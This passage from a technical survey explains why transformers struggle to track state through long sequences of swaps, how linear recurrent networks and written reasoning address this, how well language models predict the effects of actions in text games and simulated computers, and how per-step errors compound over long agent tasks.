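|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
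| 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | A | D | B | E | C |

At the end, `4.txt` contains E. The last swap moved E there from `3.txt`, which had received it from `5.txt` three swaps earlier. A reader who missed the first swap, between `1.txt` and `3.txt`, would still get `3.txt` right but would mix up the contents of `1.txt` and `5.txt`, even though the first swap didn't involve `5.txt`. Listing the file names wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same five names are there after every swap.

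A rearrangement of a fixed set of objects is a *permutation*. Applying two permutations in a row has the same effect as applying a single one, so the whole table amounts to one of the 120 possible permutations of five files. Working out that permutation from the series is called *composing* the series.

### Circuits of fixed and growing depth

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain the difficulty using circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies what networks of simple logic gates can compute. A circuit's *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and so the number of steps that have to happen one after another. The argument involves two classes of problem:

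- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. A longer input may need more gates (up to a polynomial in its length) but never more depth. Each gate can read any number of inputs and check, for example, whether most of them are on, so these circuits are good at counting.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads only a few inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of steps. NC1 includes everything in TC0.

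A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because a longer text gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add any layers. Two of the three researchers had already proved that a TC0 circuit can do everything such a transformer does to produce one token, if the number of digits in the transformer's calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is *complete* for NC1, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it.

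If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five files through any number of swaps, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible. If they are right, every such transformer fails beyond some number of swaps.

The number five matters because smaller sets have a shortcut. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes it for three objects. Every rearrangement can be built from two moves, a rotation that shifts each object one place along and a swap of two particular objects. A swap reverses the effect of the rotations that follow it. A reader can therefore find the final arrangement by adding up the rotations, counting each as +1 after an even number of swaps and −1 after an odd number, and checking whether the total number of swaps is odd. A TC0 circuit can do this counting. Four objects also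 break down into counts, though less simply, and five is the smallest number for which this fails.

### The unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that several well-known conjectures were refuted within weeks in October, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted independently. Those conjectures concern how long it takes to solve certain problems, not how deep a circuit must be, and refuting them doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1. In early November, Göller and Manuel's *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) still said that a separation between the two classes might be found. A proof that they differ may be far off, since researchers can't yet show that even one problem in NP (roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs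 circuits whose size grows faster than the input.

One version of the limit needs no unproven assumption. If a transformer's numbers have the same number of digits however long the text is, it can solve only problems in the weaker class AC0, whose gates can't count. Tracking permutations of five objects is provably outside that class. Real models use fixed-size numbers, but Merrill and colleagues point out that under this definition a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, so the definition may understate what transformers can do at the lengths people use.

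The main proof assumes that TC0 and NC1 are not equal. If they turned out to be equal, the proof would fail, but a transformer still might not be able to learn to compose permutations. The experimental results below don't depend on this assumption.

### How trained transformers combine permutations

Li and colleagues trained small language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, with the models outputting the arrangement after every step. They then looked for signs of several possible algorithms, for example by replacing the activations for the opening part of a sequence at a given layer and checking whether the answer changed.

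They found no sign that the models apply the permutations one at a time in order. Many models instead learned an *associative* algorithm, which uses the fact that one can group permutations freely as long as they stay in order:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

The first layer combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on, so $l$ layers can combine $2^l$ permutations. Seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100 permutations. Until the end, the activations mostly describe the combined effect of a stretch of changes rather than the arrangement at that point. For files, that would be like knowing that commands 5 to 8 together swap two names, but not yet what is in either file.

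Other models learned a *parity-associative* algorithm. Attention heads in the early layers pick out the permutations that take an odd number of swaps, and the model uses these to work out whether the final arrangement is odd or even. This rules out half of the possible answers. The model then combines permutations in groups, as before, to find the correct answer among those that remain.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly. Those with the parity step generally failed at shorter lengths, and they lost the exact arrangement while still getting its parity right. Which algorithm a model learned depended largely on chance. Changing only the order of the training data could switch it, while model size made little difference. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language.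 Tang and colleagues saw no layer-by-layer updating in the boxes task.

Merrill and colleagues found that, in practice, small transformers needed more layers to compose longer sequences. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how far a small transformer could follow a sequence of random five-object permutations in one pass. It followed about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The longest sequences had 128 steps, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

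The depth limit is harder to see in full-size language models. He and colleagues described the same problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. When the models had to answer immediately, none scored above 3%, where guessing would give 1.7%. The researchers say this agrees with their theory, but the models did just as badly with only four rotations, and on a version that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, which a TC0 circuit can do. A lack of layers can't explain either failure. The models probably never learned a procedure for the task, or couldn't use the long table of rotations in the prompt quickly enough.

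### Writing down the intermediate states

Written reasoning removes the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all of its layers. A result computed in the top layer can then enter the bottom layer. For the five files, the model could write the table above one row at a time, computing each row from only the previous row and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. The five files are such a machine, with 120 states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly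 the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also concludes that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to track permutations of five objects, for a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits.

Intermediate steps help only if they contain useful information. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write the running result after every permutation solved sequences of every length up to 128. When filler or random tokens replaced the written results, accuracy dropped from 100% to chance. Filler gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no intermediate result to build on.

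Models that wrote results, but not after every permutation, did no better than guessing. In theory, a transformer should be able to combine two permutations for each result it writes, so the obstacle here was presumably training, not depth. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Trained models can fall far short of what the proofs allow. With its full written reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight.

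An agent's command history is a poor substitute for these written results. It only restates the problem unless the agent or its tools also record each file's contents after each exchange.

### Networks that carry a state forward

A *recurrent* network reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size state after each one. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network could learn to compose permutations with a single layer, even in long sequences. But recurrent networks are slow to train on long texts, because each update can't start until the previous one finishes.

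*Linear* recurrent networks avoid the wait by using only multiplication and addition to update the state $H$ at token $x_i$:

$$H_i = A(x_i)\,H_{i-1} + B(x_i)$$

Software can group these updates and compute them in parallel, much as the associative algorithm groups permutations. But some designs, such as Mamba, restrict $A$ to a diagonal matrix, which rescales each row of the state separately and can't move anything between rows. Merrill and colleagues proved that these networks, like transformers, are confined to TC0.

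DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses $A = I - \beta k k^\top$, where the network computes the number $\beta$ and the direction $k$ (a vector of length 1) from the current token. A state with two rows, one for each of two files, is enough to show the difference between overwriting and swapping:

$$\beta = 1,\; k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}: \; A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2,\; k = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}: \; A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

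The matrix on the left erases the first row so that $B$ can write new contents there, and the matrix on the right swaps the two rows. The original DeltaNet kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With the second $k$ and $\beta = 1$, the matrix would replace both rows with their average, and the difference between them would be lost.

The matrix multiplies anything in the direction $k$ by $1 - \beta$, an *eigenvalue* of the matrix. A swap needs an eigenvalue of −1, and *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) introduced the change that allows this. According to *M²RNN* (2026), networks with only positive eigenvalues can't even compute parity. Each matrix of this form performs at most one swap, and rearranging $n$ objects can take $n-1$ swaps, so some designs apply several matrices per token.

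In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task closer to real work, tracking variables in Python sessions. Each session shuffles the values of five variables and occasionally prints one. They trained networks with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands. In all five training runs, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the values and continued to do so in longer sessions. A transformer of the same size and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues both failed. In the successful network that they examined, a single head did the tracking, with $\beta$ almost always close to 2. Restricting that head to positive eigenvalues made the predictions worse, while restricting any other head had no effect.

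However, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several of these networks on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512, and all had low accuracy on the full set of five-object permutations. A fixed-size state also limits recall. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks are weaker than transformers at recalling details from a long text, which an agent also has to do. Siems and colleagues point out that real programs often hide a change, for example by swapping two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The network then has to track a probability for each possible state. When a printed value rules out some states, the network should rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as in the belief update for POMDPs, but a linear update can't do this. In bad cases, the values shrink towards zero.

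Another way to carry a state forward is to modify a transformer. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) let a model reason while it reads text in short chunks. After each chunk, a small added module uses the activations from a late layer to write a brief thought, such as "tails" after a coin flip. Another module compresses the thought into a fixed-size block of numbers, which the model adds to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. Like written reasoning, this sends results from the top layers back to the bottom, but it doesn't lengthen the text.

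Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on problems with up to 10, 20 or 40 changes and tested on longer problems with up to 100. One task was to track a single on-off state, and the other was to track several numeric variables that affect one another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | On-off state: trained to 10 | to 20 | to 40 | Variables: trained to 10 | to 20 | to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
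| Immediate answer | 55 | 58 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Written reasoning | 12 | 38 | 64 | 7 | 35 | 88 |
| Thinking States | 98 | 99 | 100 | 34 | 87 | 98 |

After training on short problems, written reasoning scored below chance on the on-off task, probably because the written steps went wrong on longer problems and often produced no valid answer. Thinking States did much better, but its training data must mark where in the text each intermediate result becomes available, which is easy for coin flips and harder for most other tasks. On school-level maths problems, Thinking States scored 42%, compared with 60.5% for written reasoning.

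### Which file and database operations are hard

The TC0 argument shows that a model needs more layers or must write more as sequences grow, and that no trick based on counting avoids this. But the theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models have a maximum. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give 256,000 tokens as an example. The associative algorithm could combine that many changes in 18 rounds, and large models have several dozen layers, so the argument doesn't prove that a present-day model must lose track of swaps within its context window.

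The proofs by Merrill and colleagues also concern the worst case: a model fails if it gets even one sequence wrong. He and colleagues show that for random five-object permutations the average case is just as bad. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can do noticeably better than guessing on long enough sequences. But few agents spend their time shuffling things at random. Common operations differ in how much of the past one needs in order to know the present state:

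| Operation | What settles the present state |
|---|---|
| Replacing a file's contents, setting a database field to a stated value, or changing to a folder by its full path | The last such command |
| Adding to or subtracting from a stock count | The total of all changes |
| Switching a flag, or exchanging a live and a standby server | Whether the number of switches is odd |
| Rotating logs, where `app.log` becomes `app.log.1`, `app.log.1` becomes `app.log.2`, and so on | The number of rotations |
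| Exchanging several files or database tables through temporary names | Every exchange, in order |

Only the last row is the hard case, because each command there refers to whatever a name holds at the time instead of stating the new contents. The wording of a task can make the same difference. Merrill and colleagues note that a story in which five people keep trading coins is NC1-complete, but the boxes task as Kim and Schuster wrote it is not. Commands like "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5" should also be able to produce the hard case, because an empty box can serve as a temporary name.

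However, an operation that is easy in theory can still be hard for a trained model. Parity is in TC0, yet the models that answered immediately in the Thinking States experiment did little better than guess. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that transformers needed more and more layers for one kind of permutation problem that a TC0 circuit can solve at constant depth. For an agent that writes nothing down, it may therefore be more useful to distinguish changes that overwrite the earlier state from changes where the final state depends on every step, including simple toggles.

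Neither line explains the Gemini incident. It involved only a few commands, far fewer than even a two-layer transformer can learn to combine, and the agent was wrong about what one of them had done.

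## Predicting what an action will do in text games and simulated computers

In the boxes task, the text states what every operation does, but an agent using a computer has to work out what each command will change. *Next-state prediction* means predicting the state that will follow an action, or the observation that the environment will return. A *world model* is a model, or part of one, that makes these predictions. They correspond to the prediction step in the belief update for POMDPs.

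Text games are convenient for studying how well a model predicts the effects of actions. The player types a command such as "open the fridge" and the game replies with a short description. The game's program stores the true state as data, so researchers can print that state after any action and compare it with the model's prediction. They can also return to an earlier moment and try a different action, which is rarely possible on a live website.

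### GPT-4 and the ByteSized32 games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) used 31 games from ByteSized32, a collection of text games that each simulate one piece of science or everyday knowledge, such as mixing paint, in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They followed a winning series of moves through each game and recorded what every valid action would have done at each step. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the outcome of 2,954 of these actions. They gave it the true current state as a list of about ten objects and their properties and, in most conditions, the rules of the game.

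The researchers separated the direct effects of an action from changes that the game makes by itself. If the player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on. The game then fills the cup standing under it. In symbols, the first function below covers the tap and the second covers the cup:

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(s^{\text{act}}_{t+1})$$

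They also compared having GPT-4 write out the full next state with having it write out only what changed. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on cases where something did change. Either a person or a language model wrote the rules.

| What GPT-4 predicted | Human rules: full state | Human rules: changes only | Model's rules: full state | Model's rules: changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | 77.1 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
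| The game's own changes | 38.6 | 22.2 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 59.5 |

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting what would happen to the cup than to the tap. The bottom row is higher than the middle one because many actions have only a direct effect. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change at once, it often omitted the game's own changes, including some it got right when asked about them separately. It handled simple yes-or-no properties well and made most of its errors on properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's focus.

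Wang and colleagues conclude that writing only the changes, rather than the full state, helps when nothing changes and hurts when something does. The benefit is clear, since an empty list is easier to write than an accurate copy of ten objects. The harm is clear only with the human rules. With the model's rules, the two formats did about equally well when something changed.

Four of the researchers tried the task on five games on which GPT-4 did poorly. They got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4. This comparison overstates the usual gap, because the researchers chose those games for their difficulty for GPT-4 and aimed for a sample in which it was right half the time.

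GPT-4 is now an old model, and a far smaller one nearly matched its overall score a year later. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then used reinforcement learning, which here meant rewarding it when its prediction matched the true next state. Accuracy is in per cent:

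| Model | Something changed | Nothing changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, untrained | 0.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| After imitation | 24.2 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.8 | 83.7 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

The overall column is misleading in the same way as overall scores on the boxes task. Reinforcement learning added 45 points where nothing changed and less than 10 where something did, so the small model mostly learned to recognize actions with no effect. GPT-4's scores here are for the format with human rules and changes only, which was not its best format for cases where something changed.

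### Training on recorded play

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *From Word to World* by training small models on large numbers of recorded games. They used five environments:

- ALFWorld, with household chores such as putting a pillow on an armchair
- ScienceWorld, with school experiments such as measuring the melting point of tin
- TextWorld, with computer-generated adventures involving rooms, keys and doors
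- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- StableToolBench, with single requests to online services, such as one that looks up bank codes

The model reads the true history up to some point and the next action, then predicts the text that the environment will return and whether the task is now complete. Both predictions must match exactly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 40,000 games played by GPT-4o for each of the first three environments, on 70,000 shopping sessions and on 160,000 service requests. They compared these with larger commercial models that received instructions, either alone or with three examples. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

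| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |
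| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 49.3 |

Without examples, GPT-5 scored below even GPT-4o mini on ALFWorld, and three examples nearly doubled its score. Three examples can't teach a model much about kitchens, but they do show how the game words its replies, so much of what GPT-5 lacked was presumably the wording. The gap between GPT-5 and a trained 7B model therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 understands a kitchen far less well.

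Exact match also counts harmless differences in the trained models' predictions as errors. In one TextWorld game, the player examined a wooden door. The real game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door", and the trained model predicted that the door "looks well-built". The prediction counted as wrong, even though both describe the same closed door.

The 99% on ALFWorld has its own qualification. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the models received a description of the starting state that the player never sees, including what is inside closed cupboards. They therefore had to know the rules and keep track of changes, but they didn't have to cope with missing information as an agent does. (The ScienceWorld description has gaps, though. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the entry for the kitchen repeats the contents of the bathroom.)

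In StableToolBench, the missing information is mostly facts about the world. When the action was a request for the codes of Japanese banks, the trained model returned a well-formed list of invented banks with codes such as 01234567. Better state tracking would not have produced the right codes.

### Replaying the actions in the real environment

If the exact wording matters little, a better test is whether an agent that relies on the predictions would do the right things. Li and colleagues let an agent play a whole task against the world model, which made up every observation. They then took the agent's list of actions and replayed it in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* compares the result with how the same agent does when it plays the real game:

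$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when playing the real environment}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the agent loses little by practising in the simulation. The trained Qwen model's ratio, averaged over seven agents, was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

The model matched the real text more often in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its simulation of WebShop was less useful. Many of its errors in TextWorld were probably differences in wording that didn't affect the player. The TextWorld result also makes the simulation look more useful than it was, because the task that Li and colleagues print lists every step to take, and an agent could follow such a list whatever the model predicted.

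In WebShop, the model predicts most pages correctly but has to invent the search results, because it has no information about what the shop stocks. An agent that picks an invented product fails when its clicks are replayed in the real environment. Li and colleagues confirmed this by starting each simulated session with real search results, which raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. The drop in WebShop therefore comes mainly from missing facts about the shop, which one real observation can supply.

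The ratio is a coarse measure, since it can exceed 1 and is unstable when an agent rarely succeeds. GPT-4o mini completed 6% of the real shopping tasks and 1% on replay, so its ratio of 0.16 is based on only a few completed tasks.

The world models were also less reliable with agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, whose games they were trained on. Training only on competent play gives a model little chance to learn what happens after a bad move. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 of GPT-4o's games with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

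Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the 1.5-billion model already learned most of the rules of the three games, and about 20,000 recorded games were enough training data. Larger models still predicted WebShop and StableToolBench more accurately. Accuracy levelled off at roughly 70,000 sessions in WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 requests in StableToolBench. In these two environments a model has to learn mostly separate facts, such as the contents of a shop's catalogue or the answers of thousands of online services, rather than the limited set of rules in a game.

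### Simulating web pages, terminals and phones

A real computer has too many facts to list after every command, so researchers usually have a model predict what the agent will see next. For web pages, many have it predict only the changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, explains that a page can fill thousands of tokens while a typical click alters a few elements. Wu and colleagues also trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict only the changes. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and invented changes, rose from 50% after imitation to 65% after reinforcement learning.

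*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most ambitious simulator so far. The team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains: command-line terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls through MCP (a common standard for connecting models to tools), Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Screens appear as text outlines, which leave out whatever an app doesn't display. The models write out their reasoning before they predict.

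Predicting a terminal's output may require reasoning. In one example, a command requests data from a local web server and passes the reply to a program that formats it. To predict the output, the model has to infer that the server never started because Node.js was never installed. The request then fails without printing an error, because of an option in the command, and the formatting program reports an error because its input is empty. Someone who saw only the final error message would probably look for the fault in the wrong place.

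Zuo and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 moments in real sessions by strong agents. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real output and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The judge requires an exact match only where the result is predictable, such as the contents of a file the agent wrote. A plausible value is enough for a process number or the version of a preinstalled program. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, is therefore not a percentage of correct predictions. The second column below shows the Qwen model before it was trained as a world model.

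| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | Qwen3.5 (397B) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 68 | 68 | 70 | 55 |
| Web search | 38 | 31 | 37 | 35 |
| Terminal | 58 | 55 | 54 | 59 |
| Software engineering | 68 | 64 | 66 | 64 |
| Android | 60 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Web browser | 51 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
| Desktop | 68 | 61 | 69 | 67 |
| Average | 59 | 55 | 58 | 57 |

Qwen-AgentWorld has the highest average, but it leads GPT-5.4, which had no special training for this that we know of, by less than half a point. Training raised the smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, from 48 to 56, a bigger gain than the large model's. Every model did worst on web search because the right answer depends on what is on the web, the same kind of problem as in the simulated shop. Two other judge models were more lenient than GPT-5.2 but ranked the simulators in almost the same order. The benchmark's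 published results don't include the newest frontier models of late 2026.

### A simulator that writes down the state

Qwen-AgentWorld works from the history of the session, as most agents do. This can lead to wrong predictions when an action has a lasting effect but no visible result. Deleting `report.txt` usually prints nothing, yet a later command to display the file should give an error. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate Trace2Env, a simulator that keeps an explicit record of the state and needs no training.

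In Trace2Env, a language model first turns recorded sessions into a reference work on the environment, called the *worldbook*. It contains the possible actions, the kinds of fact worth tracking, examples of real output and general rules, with notes on which sessions support each one. During a simulation, a language model consults the worldbook and the record of the current state. For every action, it proposes an observation and a list of changes to the record. Ordinary software checks the changes against the rules before saving them. If the record has no entry for a file, the simulator treats the file's existence as unknown.

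Long and colleagues tested the parts separately on four domains of AgentWorldBench and three simulated business systems, using the same kind of rating. The table shows the averages with two language models.

| Simulator | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the history | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| State record and checks, no worldbook | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldbook in the prompt, no state record | 74.4 | 74.9 |
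| Trace2Env (both) | 75.9 | 75.8 |

Most of the gain came from knowing the environment, and the state record alone added less than two points. But this is a poor test of the state record, because each prediction starts from a true history, without any mistakes the simulator would have made earlier.

Replaying the agent's simulated actions in the real game removes that help. In ALFWorld, an agent completed 93% of tasks in the real game and 97% in a simulator made with a plain prompt, but only 3% of tasks succeeded when the researchers replayed the actions from the simulator in the real game. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88% of tasks in the simulator and 85% on replay. In ScienceWorld, 45% of tasks succeeded on replay with the plain prompt and 60% with Trace2Env.

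An agent can thus win easily in a simulator because the simulator is wrong. In the example Long and colleagues give, the agent tries to `put` a tissue box somewhere. ALFWorld does nothing, because the command it accepts is `move`. The plain simulator reported success and stayed consistent with that mistake afterwards, much as the Gemini agent continued from a folder that probably didn't exist. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and kept the box in the agent's hands until the agent used `move`.

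If many of the failures were like this one, the 3% reflects ignorance of ALFWorld's vocabulary more than poor state tracking. The replay test compared only the plain prompt with the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the state record contributed.

### Better predictions and better actions

An agent can use predictions to check an action before taking it. Li and colleagues tried this in WebShop, where a purchase can't be undone. Before buying, the agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would complete the task, and continued shopping if the prediction was no. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%. Allowing more checks didn't reliably help. Wu and colleagues used a world model to predict the results of several possible actions on a web page, and another model to choose among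 them. Replacing the imitation-trained world model with the much more accurate one raised the agent's success rate from 12.1% to 14.3%.

Other researchers train the agent itself to predict, hoping it will then choose better actions. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict single observations, then tested it as an agent. Its score rose from 33% to 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64% to 68% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software. The explicit predictions in its reasoning during the terminal tasks were right 78% of the time, up from 70%. Zuo and colleagues take this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better scores.

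The evidence is weaker than that, because any extra training can change how a model behaves in other ways. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of learning to predict from these other effects. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation, and varied only the reward. They rewarded one copy for predictions that resembled the true observation. They rewarded another for predictions that resembled a real observation from an unrelated moment, so that it learned false outcomes. They rewarded a third at random. The table shows the results in ALFWorld, in per cent. In some tests, the agent could see a list of the actions that the game would accept.

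| Reward | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt: with list | One attempt: no list | Solved at least once in 64 attempts: with list | 64 attempts: no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 1.1 |
| True observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 9.0 | 83.9 | 52.9 |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 14.5 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Random | 52.8 | 30.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 74.1 |

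The model trained on false outcomes was much worse at predicting than the one trained on true outcomes, but nearly as good at acting. Training on true outcomes gave the best results for a single attempt with the list, but the worst of the three without it. A different training method, in which the model learns from a teacher's probabilities for each word, also produced similar agents from true and false observations.

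Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training made the agent less repetitive and more likely to consider alternatives. With the list, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps in loops, compared with 2% to 3% after training. The researchers also cite earlier work in which rewards with little or no information about the right answer still improved models' reasoning scores.

This is strong evidence that a rise in an agent's score after training on predictions doesn't prove that the predictions helped, but weaker evidence that prediction is useless. The untrained model's actions failed 63% of the time with the list and 98% without it, so almost any training that led it to produce valid commands would have looked like progress. In ScienceWorld, no version solved more than 2% of tasks in one attempt, so a difference between versions would be hard to detect. False expectations might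 hold back a better agent more often. Che and colleagues mention a controlled study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

The Qwen team's model was a much better agent to begin with, so clumsiness is a less likely explanation for its gains. But Zuo and colleagues report no comparison with false or random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning what commands do.

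A transcript from the audit shows that a model can act against its own prediction. The model that had learned false outcomes was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It wrote that heating the apple there wouldn't work, because there was no apple inside. It then considered the stove, decided to try the microwave anyway, and heated the apple.

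## How errors build up over many actions and what model size changes

A model that gets 99% of steps right sounds reliable, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task. Suppose that each step is right with probability $p$, that errors are independent of each other, and that a single error ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps all succeed with probability

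$$P(n) = p^n$$

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1, so halving the error rate doubles the achievable length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it makes tasks ten times longer possible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that scores on short tasks can level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

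### Where the formula goes wrong

Agents can repair errors, which the formula ignores. Suppose an agent with correct beliefs goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and an agent with a wrong belief corrects it with probability $r$. Over a long task, the share of steps at which the agent is wrong settles at

$$\frac{e}{e + r}$$

If the chance $e$ of an error at each step is 1% and the agent never corrects itself, it eventually becomes permanently wrong. If it has a 10% chance of correcting itself at each step, it is wrong about 9% of the time in the long run, and with a 50% chance, only about 2%. An agent can therefore do well by making few errors or by catching them quickly. Catching an error doesn't always repair the damage, since an agent that overwrote a file because of a mistaken belief can't restore it by correcting the belief.

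Some errors are harmless, such as being wrong about a file the agent never uses again. Errors also often share a cause. For example, an agent might misunderstand the commands on one computer in a hundred, get every step wrong there, and make no mistakes anywhere else. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, but it would still complete 99% of its tasks, however long they were.

One error can cause others. If Gupta's account of the Gemini incident is right, a series of ordinary `move` commands destroyed data because one folder was missing.

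### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when told exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names one or more words and the model adds their values to a running total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39.

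The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The state is a single number, and every change to it is visible to the model. The problem is also easy in terms of circuit complexity, since addition is in TC0.
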